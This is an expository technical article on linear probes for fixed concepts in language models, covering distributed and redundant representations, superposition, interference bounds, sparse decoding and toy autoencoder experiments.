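# Probing for Fixed Concepts in Language Models When Features Are Spread Across Many Units

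## Concepts, units and probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a larger neural network. An investigator picks a property of text in advance, such as "this text is French" or "this statement is false", runs labelled examples through a language model, and records the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. The investigator then trains the classifier to predict the label from those numbers. If the classifier predicts well on examples it was not trained on, the model's internal state carries information about the property. Linguists use probes to find out what grammar a model has learned, and safety researchers use them to look for backdoors.

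A model may spread such a property over thousands of numbers, keep several copies of it, or store it in the same numbers as unrelated properties. A probe can score well in all of these cases, so a good score doesn't show where the model stores the property or whether the model uses it.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts. An attention step moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then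 transforms each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds something to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention adds its output. This running sum is the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to.

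Inside the MLP, a matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to a longer one, a nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and a second matrix $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length: $\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ are the neurons. Llama2-7B, a fairly small open model, has 352,256 of them. A unit is any single number computed inside the network, such as a neuron or one coordinate of the residual stream. An activation is the value of a unit on a given input, or the whole vector of values in a layer.

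*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the reason for distinguishing "neuron" from "unit". Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes affect what the MLP computes. The axes of the residual stream are not special in this way. One could rotate the entire stream and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it without changing what the model computes. So a neuron might have a meaning of its own, but there is no particular reason to expect one for a single coordinate of the residual stream.

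A concept is a property that people name and label. A fixed concept is one that the investigator chooses before the search and keeps the same across inputs, layers and models. A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not anyone has a word for it. A chosen concept may not match any of the network's features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Nanda and colleagues (2023), who trained probes on a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for black stones against white stones were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" were 99% accurate. The network did represent the state of the board, but it represented stones as "mine" or "yours" rather than as black or white.

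### Four ways to store a concept

Suppose a layer has four neurons, with activations (0, 0, 0, 0) on English text and (3, 0, 0, 0) on French text. This arrangement is convenient for investigators because the first neuron is enough to detect French, and deleting it removes the information.

In a distributed representation, many units together represent a feature. Suppose two neurons both rise and fall with text length, which is unrelated to language, and French adds 1 to the first neuron and subtracts 1 from the second. English texts might then give (2, 2) or (7, 7), and French texts (3, 1) or (8, 6). A value of 3 in the first neuron is weak evidence of French, because an English text of the right length gives (3, 3). But the first value minus the second is always 0 for English and 2 for French. The feature lies along the direction (1, −1), so detecting it clearly requires combining both neurons.

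Redundancy means that the same information can be read from several separate sets of units. If French gives (3, 0, 3, 0), either the first or the third neuron is enough to identify it. If deleting the first doesn't change the model's behaviour, that is very little evidence about whether the model was relying on it. Something similar happens in real models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons that substitute for one another through "redundant voting". In the experiments of *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a freshly trained probe still identified the language of a text more than 99.7% of the time after an intervention had removed the directions that seemed to carry that information.

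In superposition, a layer represents more recoverable features than it has dimensions. A plane has only two perpendicular directions, so three features in a plane must overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through three directions at 120° to one another, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If these directions represent "French", "about cooking" and "contains a date", a French text with neither of the other properties produces the activation (1, 0). A feature's reading is the dot product of its direction and the activation, found by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. The readings are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others. The two −0.5s are interference, the errors that an active feature causes in the readings of features whose directions overlap with its own. Setting negative readings to zero removes these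 errors and recovers all three features exactly.

A French text about cooking is harder to decode because its activation is the sum of two directions. The sum is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active features appear at half strength. If the text also contains a date, the three directions sum to (0, 0). A text with none of the properties has the same activation, so no decoder can tell the two apart. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. The more features are active at once, the wider a layer must be for reliable reading.

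Spreading and crowding are separate properties. For example, the direction (1, −1) spreads one feature over two neurons that still have room for another. Real layers can combine all of these arrangements, with some features crowded together and others copied.

### What a polysemantic neuron does not prove

Researchers who study neurons one at a time often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated properties, such as French and dates. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more features than neurons, so features have to share neurons. However, the presence of polysemantic neurons does not by itself establish superposition.

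Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which neurons are polysemantic but the features don't interfere. Two features each start with a neuron to themselves, along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic, but the two directions are still perpendicular. If the features have strengths 2 and 1, the neurons' activations are 0.71 and 2.12. Projecting these activations onto the first direction gives 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 2.12 ≈ 2, and projecting them onto the second gives 1, which recovers the strengths of both features.

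A neuron can respond to two features without superposition even in a layer whose activations are never negative, where two perpendicular directions cannot share a neuron. If the features have directions (1, 1) and (0, 1), the second neuron responds to both, but the first neuron's activation still gives the first feature exactly, and subtracting it from the second neuron's activation gives the second feature. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with at least as many neurons as features. To establish superposition, an investigator has to compare the number of recoverable features with the number of dimensions, and a single neuron's responses are not enough to do this.

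### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these pictures treat a feature as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that trained networks really work this way. In symbols, the activation on an input $x$ is approximately a weighted sum,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $f_j(x)$ is its strength on that input. Working out from a text whether it is French may take a very complicated computation. The hypothesis concerns only the last step, in which the network writes the answer into the activation by adding a multiple of a fixed vector.

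The strong form of the hypothesis, which covers every feature, appears to be false. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that two small language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. A linear probe can still work on such a circle, depending on the concept. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a straight line can separate Monday from the other six, or the weekend from the working week, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

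The weak form covers only some features. Lee and colleagues object that it can't be refuted, because anyone can reply to a counterexample that it was not one of the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for one model, one place in that model, one feature and one distribution of inputs. An experiment can then contradict the claim, and a probe for a fixed concept requires only this narrower version.

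### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}$$

The probe learns only the weights $w$, one for each unit, and the offset $b$, while the model stays frozen. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. This problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

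Researchers judge a probe by its score on held-out data, because a linear probe on a layer with $m$ units has $m$ weights and can nearly always fit any labelling of $m + 1$ or fewer training examples, even a random one. They train the probe on one set of examples, choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on a second, and report the result on a third. When the two classes are equally common, accuracy is a natural score, and chance is 50%. Another common score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one.

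Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made a damaged copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes on the activation at the last token to tell originals from copies, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for choosing settings. They then tested the probes on other researchers' collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, whose errors are usually subtler. The probes separated these sentences better than the models' own probabilities did, but they were worse at separating plausible from implausible sentences when both were grammatical. The second result is evidence that the probes had found something closer to grammar than to general oddness.

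The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares the classifiers to thermometers placed throughout a network. Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers for the classes that the networks were learning to predict. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. Later layers are computed from earlier ones and cannot contain more information about the image, so the error fell because the classes became easier for a linear classifier to extract. According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), language researchers had arrived at the same method by 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

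### A concept spread over 1,600 neurons

Suppose a concept raises the activity of each of 1,600 neurons by 0.1 standard deviations. The rest of each neuron's activity is normally distributed noise, independent across neurons, and half of the inputs contain the concept. An observer who sees only one neuron can best detect the concept by setting a threshold midway between the neuron's average activity with and without it. The threshold is then 0.05 standard deviations from each average, and the observer is right for 52% of inputs.

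The concept raises the sum over all 1,600 neurons by 160. Independent noise partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the sum is only $\sqrt{1600} = 40$. The average sums with and without the concept are therefore four standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them is two standard deviations from each, which puts about 98% of cases on the correct side. For $n$ neurons, the accuracy is $\Phi(0.05\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

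| Neurons in the sum | Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 800 | 2.8 | 92% |
| 1,600 | 4.0 | 98% |

A probe using a random half of the 1,600 neurons still reaches 92% accuracy, and so does a probe using the other half. The concept is easy to detect, deleting 800 neurons barely lowers accuracy, and no single neuron is the concept's location. A method that ranks the neurons by how well each separates the classes will still put one first, but the order is due to chance because all 1,600 are equally good.

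The example makes two assumptions that raise the probe's accuracy. The first is that the neurons are already known to need equal weights. A probe that has to estimate the weights from 50 examples of each class, by subtracting one class average from the other, gets about 81%. The second is that the noise is independent across neurons. If the noise in every pair of neurons has a correlation of just 0.01, the full sum drops to 69%, because shared noise does not cancel. Half of the neurons then give 68%, so the redundancy is even greater.

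Real models show a milder version of the same pattern. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) divided the neurons of Llama2-7B into 5,504 sets of 64, ranked by how well they indicated various language skills, and even the lowest-ranked sets beat chance. In wide image networks, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found that random chunks of the final layer could classify on their own, with error falling roughly as one over the square root of the chunk's size. Wang and colleagues could also read grammaticality from small random subsets of units, but subsets selected for the purpose did better, and their advantage grew as the subsets shrank. Grammaticality, at least, is spread less evenly across the units than the concept in the example.

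### Detection, localisation and use

"The model represents French" can mean that the concept is readable from the activations (detection), that particular units or directions carry it (localisation), or that the model's behaviour depends on it (use).

Held-out accuracy is evidence that a probe has detected a concept if it exceeds both chance and the accuracy the probe could reach without the model. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the concept is absent, because the probe may have had too few examples or the concept may require a nonlinear probe.

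A concept is localised in a set of units if a probe can read it from those units but not from the others. A concept encoded in a single neuron meets both conditions. In the 1,600-neuron example, a probe can read the concept from any large random subset, but also from the remaining neurons, so the concept has no narrow location.

Evidence that a model uses a concept has to come from changing the activations and watching the output, because a probe's score doesn't depend on what the model does with the activations after they are recorded. Suppose two models share the layer of 1,600 neurons, but the next layer reads only the first 100 in one model and ignores the concept in the other. Any probe on the shared layer scores the same for both. Deleting the first 100 neurons removes the first model's only access to the concept, yet a probe on the remaining 1,500 still reads it with 97% accuracy.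 If a third model's next layer sums all 1,600, the same deletion hardly affects the model, even though it uses the concept constantly. A change in output that is specific to the concept is therefore good evidence that the model uses it, but an unchanged output is weak evidence that it doesn't, a caution that Barez and colleagues also attach to experiments that erase information.

Other authors make similar distinctions. Lee and colleagues distinguish between how a representation forms and how it is used. Shi and colleagues use a finer scale with six levels. The lowest requires only that some decoder do better than guessing, while the highest requires an account that predicts how the model will behave under interventions nobody has tried. A successful probe ranks near the bottom of this scale.

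## What a linear readout can recover when features overlap

If a layer stores features as directions, one can calculate what a linear probe will read from it. Suppose a layer with $m$ dimensions holds $d$ features, at most $k$ of which are active on any one text. The activation is then the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis, plus a remainder $\xi$ that the features don't account for:

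$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j w_j + \xi$$

A probe for feature $i$ with weights $v$ computes the dot product of $v$ and $h$, which splits into three parts:

$$v \cdot h = \underbrace{(v \cdot w_i)\, f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (v \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{interference}} + \underbrace{v \cdot \xi}_{\text{noise}}$$

The interference depends on how much the probe overlaps with the other features' directions, and the probe need not point along its own feature's direction, $w_i$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give an example with a "cat" feature along (0.5, 0.87) and a "happy" feature along (1, 0). A probe along the "cat" direction would pick up half the strength of "happy". But the probe (0, 1.15) is perpendicular to "happy" and still reads "cat" at full strength, since 1.15 × 0.87 ≈ 1. Similarly, the probe (1, −0.58) reads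 "happy" at full strength and is perpendicular to "cat".

However, both probes are 15% longer than the feature directions, so they amplify noise by 15% if the noise is equally strong in all directions. If the two features were only 10° apart, the probes would amplify noise by a factor of 5.8.

Such probes exist for every feature at once as long as no feature's direction is a linear combination of the others, which requires $d \leq m$. With more features than dimensions, at least one probe must pick up interference. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of directions, from linear accessibility, where linear probes can recover the weights. Researchers have often treated the two as the same.

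### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is independently active with probability $p$, and has strength 1 when active. The readout's score is $R^2$, one minus its mean squared error divided by the variance of the feature. Perfect recovery gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

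The two features contribute equally to the variance of $h$, so the best linear estimate of either one has $R^2 = 1/2$, however rare the features are. A ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, does much better. The readout takes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ as the estimate of $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ as the estimate of $f_2$. This is wrong only when both features are active, because then $h = 0$, the same as when neither is. That happens with probability $p^2$, so

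$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.1$ this is 0.89, and at $p = 0.01$ it is 0.99. So a linear readout can miss half the variance of a feature that a slightly different readout recovers almost perfectly. For $p$ above 1/3, however, the ReLU readout is worse than the linear one.

However, most probes for fixed concepts are classifiers, which only need to separate active from inactive cases with a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 on $h$ detects the first feature just as well as the ReLU does, failing only when both features are active. At $p = 0.01$ the AUC is 0.995 while the linear $R^2$ is still 0.5, so how good the probe looks depends heavily on which score an investigator reports.

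Classifiers can fail in a similar way, though. If $h = 2f_1 + f_2$, the four combinations of features give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a lookup table recovers both features exactly. But $f_2$ is active at 1 and 3 and inactive at 0 and 2, so no single threshold on $h$ separates the active cases from the inactive ones. If the four combinations are equally common, the best threshold is right 75% of the time. A low linear probe score on either measure therefore doesn't show that the concept is absent.

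### When no readout works

Sometimes the information is lost. For example, if the directions for "French", "about cooking" and "contains a date" lie in a plane at 120° to one another, a text with all three features has the same activation as a text with none. The other six combinations still have distinct activations.

No classifier could do better than a linear one here. The dot product with the French direction is 1, 0.5, 0.5 or 0 when French is active, and 0, −0.5, −0.5 or −1 when it isn't. A threshold of 0.25 correctly classifies seven of the eight combinations. It fails only when all three features are active, which happens in one in a million texts if each feature is independently active in 1% of them.

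Recovery is harder when feature strengths vary, because adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. For example, strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) produce the same activation. A decoder can distinguish them only with an assumption about the features, such as that few are active at once.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

Three directions in a plane can't all be more than 120° apart. The general version of this limit is the Welch bound, which Welch derived in 1974 and applied to the design of signals for multichannel communications, according to *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009). For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m < d$ dimensions,

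$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

The proof uses the $d \times d$ matrix of dot products between directions. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least $d^2/m$, the value reached when $m$ eigenvalues all equal $d/m$. Subtracting $d$ for the diagonal leaves at least $d(d-m)/m$, spread over $d(d-1)$ entries. The average squared overlap is therefore at least $(d-m)/(m(d-1))$, and the largest overlap is at least the square root of that.

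For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, which the 120° arrangement attains. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model's residual stream, it is 0.016. Adding more features hardly changes this, because the bound never exceeds $1/\sqrt{m}$. Random directions also typically overlap by about 0.016, but the largest overlap among all 500 billion pairs is about 0.11.

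The limit still applies if we choose the probes separately from the feature directions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) proves a version of it for the dot products between probes and features. The proof assumes only that each probe reads its own feature at full strength and that the layer has $m$ dimensions.

### Interference on a typical text

Each overlap may be tiny, but a probe picks up the sum of the overlaps with everything else that is active. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, bounds this sum for random directions. The overlap between two random directions has mean zero and variance $1/m$. If $k$ other features are active with strengths of at most 1, their contributions are independent and the variances add up to at most $k/m$. The standard deviation of the interference is then about

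$$\sqrt{k/m},$$

or 0.16 for $k = 100$ and $m = 4{,}096$.

Suppose there are a million features, each either off or on at strength 1, and no other noise. The probe's output for French averages about 1 on French texts and 0 on others, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 in both cases. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from each average, so the probe classifies about 99.93% of each kind of text correctly, even though the layer has 244 times as many features as dimensions.

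Its $R^2$ is very low, however. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, no set of linear readouts can bring the total squared error below $(d - m)$ times the variance of one feature, so the average $R^2$ is at most $m/d$. This bound is 1/2 for two features in one dimension and 0.004 here. The readout can have such a low $R^2$ and still classify well with a threshold because the concept is rare. With 100 of a million features active at once, French is active on one text in 10,000, and its variance is only 0.0001, while the interference has a variance of 0.024 on every text. Most of the squared error therefore comes from small fluctuations on the 9,999 texts in 10,000 that aren't French, and a threshold ignores most of those.

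With French texts at their natural frequency, the same threshold would give about seven false alarms for every true detection. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes nearly all of the false alarms but misses about 10% of the French texts.

Vompa also simulated random directions, running 40,000 trials for each combination of settings, with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions. A normal approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

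### Reading every feature on every text

The $\sqrt{k/m}$ estimate can be badly wrong for an unusual text. Among the million random directions, the 100 with the largest positive overlaps with the French probe have an average overlap of about 0.06. A text with exactly those 100 features active would give a French reading of about 6, six times that of an ordinary French text, without being French.

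There may be no such text in practice, but a guarantee for every input has to include it. Garg and colleagues require one fixed linear map to recover all $d$ strengths to within an error $\varepsilon$, on every input with at most $k$ active features and strengths between −1 and 1. The designer may choose both the feature directions and the probes. They prove that a width of order $k^2 \log d$ is enough, and that a width of order

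$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{d}{k}$$

is necessary. The required width therefore grows almost as the square of the number of features active at once.

The proof that the larger width is enough uses directions whose overlaps are all below $\varepsilon/k$, so the interference from $k$ features cannot exceed $\varepsilon$, even if their contributions all have the same sign. Random directions have overlaps this small once $m$ is a large enough multiple of $(k/\varepsilon)^2 \log d$.

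The lower bound is harder to prove, because the probes need not point in the same directions as the features. The matrix of dot products between probes and features has rank at most $m$ and diagonal entries close to 1. By a theorem of Alon (2003), such a matrix must have a sizeable off-diagonal entry if $m$ is too small. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to every sufficiently large subset of the features. They then use Turán's theorem, a result about the number of edges in a graph, to show that some probe must overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$ with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input with only $k$ of the corresponding features active makes the reading wrong by more than $\varepsilon$.

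The lower bound also holds for on/off features and probes that only have to classify. Adding an offset and a ReLU to the probes doesn't help, since a threshold can already separate any two readings that they can. In the one-dimensional example, the ReLU only improved the estimated strengths of features that a threshold could already detect. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width, so superposition requires a large width mainly when many features are active together.

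### Sparse optimisation

A nonlinear decoder can do better by using the fact that few features are active. Basis pursuit, the standard example, finds the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation. Under suitable conditions on the directions, it exactly recovers every list with at most $k$ nonzero strengths at a width of order $k \log(d/k)$. This result comes from compressed sensing, the study of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements.

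The usual condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires the map from strengths to activations to roughly preserve the length of every list with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. Two different lists with $k$ nonzero entries differ in at most $2k$ places, so their difference can't map to zero, and the lists can't produce the same activation. Random directions have this property with high probability at about the width just given. Small overlaps alone aren't enough, since the three directions at 120° are as spread out as possible but still add up to zero.

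In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate that recovering a million concepts with $k = 100$ active at once takes about 920 dimensions with sparse optimisation and about 20,000 with a linear readout. A 4,096-dimensional model falls between the two. These figures omit the formulas' unknown constants, so they are a poor guide to where the threshold is for a real model. For $k = 100$ and an error of 0.5, the condition attached to Garg and colleagues' main lower bound holds only above about 20 million features. Their construction with random directions would need more than two million dimensions for a million features, which is worse than giving each feature its own dimension. The difference in growth is more reliable than the specific figures, with the required dimensions growing as $k^2$ for a linear readout and as $k$ for sparse optimisation.

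| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Width that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map (Garg and colleagues) | Every input with at most $k$ active features | Order $k^2 \log d$ |
| One linear map, random directions (Vompa) | Any one set of $k$ active features, with high probability | Order $k \log d$ |
| Sparse optimisation | Every input with at most $k$ active features, exactly | Order $k \log(d/k)$ |

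Investigators need the feature directions to use sparse optimisation, but *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) points out that it is unrealistic to assume anyone knows them for a trained network. The models themselves may also have limited means of decoding. Elhage and colleagues note that their small networks use a single linear map and a nonlinearity, which is much less powerful than a compressed-sensing algorithm. A transformer with many layers could in principle decode features iteratively, and Vompa cites a proof of this, but how far language models do so is unknown.

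### Why one probe can beat the worst case

An investigator with a fixed concept needs only one good probe. In the random layer above, each of the million probes is right 99.93% of the time, so about 700 of them are wrong on any given text. Vompa's bound requires about 15,300 dimensions for every reading on a given text to be within 0.5 of the truth with 99% probability, while a single probe already does well with 4,096.

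The investigator also averages over a particular set of texts. The text with a reading of 6 for French doesn't affect that average if it never appears in the test set, but it would violate a guarantee that must hold for every input. A classifier can also be correct despite errors in the strength, as long as the reading stays on the right side of the threshold.

Correlations between features can help as well. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference can reinforce the signal when features tend to occur together. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, a text that mentions December raises the reading for Christmas, usually correctly. In the extreme case where the strengths of all $d$ features vary along only $m$ dimensions, a linear readout can recover them all exactly. The $m/d$ limit on the average $R^2$ doesn't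 apply there, because it assumes uncorrelated features.

A probe that relies on such correlations can fail when the pattern breaks, as in "Christmas in July". Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with simulated activations. In a simple version with three features, the training data pairs the first feature with the second, and the second with the third. The probe has to predict whether the first feature's strength is above 0.5, and the test data pairs the first feature with the third, a combination absent from training. In larger simulations with up to 500 features, linear probes scored about 83% on new combinations. Sparse optimisation scored about 92% using directions learned from the data and about 97% using the true directions, so the activations contained information that the linear probes missed. Ordinary held-out accuracy would not have revealed this problem, because a random split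 puts the same combinations in both the training and test data.

### The probe's direction and the feature's direction

Even a perfect probe doesn't show which direction the network uses to represent a feature. In the "cat" and "happy" example, the probe for "cat" points 30° away from the "cat" direction because it has to be perpendicular to the "happy" direction.

Correlated noise has the same effect. Suppose French text adds 1 to the first of two neurons and nothing to the second, while some unrelated quantity $n$ adds the same amount to both. The activations are $(f + n,\, n)$, where $f$ is 1 for French text and 0 otherwise. The best probe has weights (1, −1), which subtract the second neuron from the first and recover $f$ exactly. Both neurons get equally large weights, although French affects only the first, so someone who read the weights as a map of where the model stores French would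 wrongly include the second.

Haufe and colleagues discussed this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). In their terms, which later work has adopted, a probe's weights are a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. A pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. To convert a filter into a pattern, one multiplies it by the covariance matrix of the activations and divides by the variance of the quantity the probe estimates. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this conversion because raw weights often fall on brain areas that carry no relevant signal and only help cancel noise. For the two neurons, the conversion turns the filter (1, −1) into the correct pattern, (1, 0).

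A simpler way to estimate the pattern is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares a range of directions between filter and pattern on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the type of bird usually matches the background, and results improved steadily as the direction got closer to the pattern. But the difference of averages is correct only if the other features are equally common in both groups. If 30% of the French texts are about cooking and 10% of the others are, the difference is the French direction plus 0.2 times the cooking direction.

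*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that the directions of fitted probes depend on the strength of the penalty and on the random seed, particularly when there are few examples. Garg and colleagues construct layers in which every probe reads its feature accurately despite being nearly perpendicular to it, even though all the feature directions nearly coincide. They do this by adding one large vector to all the feature directions and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the probes. But if all the feature and probe vectors must have length close to 1, an accurate probe must point almost along its feature.

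There is a deeper ambiguity when nobody knows the features in advance. If $W$ is the matrix of feature directions and $M$ is any invertible $d \times d$ matrix, then

$$W f = (W M)(M^{-1} f),$$

so a different set of directions with different strengths produces exactly the same activations. Only an extra assumption can favour one description over the other, and sparsity is the usual choice. With enough sparse and varied data, classical results do identify the directions, up to their order and scale. Finding them in practice is harder. With 5,000 features, the directions that Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned from simulated data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

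Changing the model's behaviour doesn't show which direction is the right one either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on two models and five traits in which investigators added a vector to the activations to shift the model's output. The vectors worked, but many vectors pointing in other directions had effects that the investigators could not tell apart from theirs.

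## Small trained networks in which the features are known

The mathematics so far describes what a readout can recover from a given arrangement of features, but not which arrangement training produces. That arrangement is hard to determine in a language model because nobody has a list of the model's true features. Researchers therefore also study very small networks trained on inputs they generate themselves, so that they know every feature. They can then find where each feature is represented in the network and compare that with a method's results.

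### The toy autoencoder

The current idea of superposition comes largely from one such network. Researchers had already proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce it. Their network receives $d$ features, squeezes them into $m < d$ dimensions, and tries to output the original features again. Each feature is active with probability $p$, at a random strength between 0 and 1, and is otherwise zero. The network computes

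$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, so anyone can read its location from the weights. Training minimises the average of

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs.

Without the ReLU, the network would keep the $m$ most important features and drop the rest, no matter how rarely features were active. With the ReLU, the number of features it stores and their arrangement depend on $p$. Elhage and colleagues give an example with five features of varying importance in two dimensions. If the features are always active, the network stores only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. At $p = 0.2$ it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At $p = 0.1$ it stores all five, arranged in a pentagon.

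The loss explains the opposite pairs. When feature $i$ is the only active one and has strength 1, the loss is

$$I_i\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2.$$

The first term is the loss from reading feature $i$ too weakly, and the second is the loss from false readings of the other features. A negative overlap adds no loss here, because the ReLU replaces it with zero. A slightly negative $b_j$ lets the ReLU remove a small positive overlap too. Overlaps add more loss when several features are active together, which rarely happens if $p$ is small.

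The switch to sharing can be abrupt. Suppose two features compete for one dimension, the first with importance 1 and the second with importance $I \leq 1$, and there is no bias. Ignoring the second feature costs $Ip/3$ on average. Storing the two in opposite directions causes errors only when both are active, and each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. The average cost is $(1+I)p^2/6$, so sharing is cheaper when

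$$p < \frac{2I}{1+I}.$$

A feature one tenth as important as a competing feature is therefore represented only if the features are active less than about 18% of the time. Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries in trained networks, and call this a phase change.

But the calculation compares only two solutions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the bias-free case exactly and found another solution when both features are common and important. In that solution, the two features point the same way and the network outputs a blend of them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the experiments and found that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions.

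### Shares of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To find what share of a dimension a stored feature has, they compared its overlap with itself to its overlaps with all the features:

$$D_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

A feature perpendicular to all the others has a share of 1. In a triangle of unit vectors, each feature has an overlap of −0.5 with each of the other two, so its share is $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$. The measured shares clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes.

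| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A layer can combine these shapes by placing them in perpendicular subspaces. For instance, a triangle and an opposite pair fit five features into three dimensions, and the features in one shape don't interfere with those in the other. Only one other feature would then interfere with a probe for a feature in the pair, whereas with random directions almost every active feature interferes a little. Elhage and colleagues call the geometry "too elegant to be true" and suspect that it is partly specific to their toy model.

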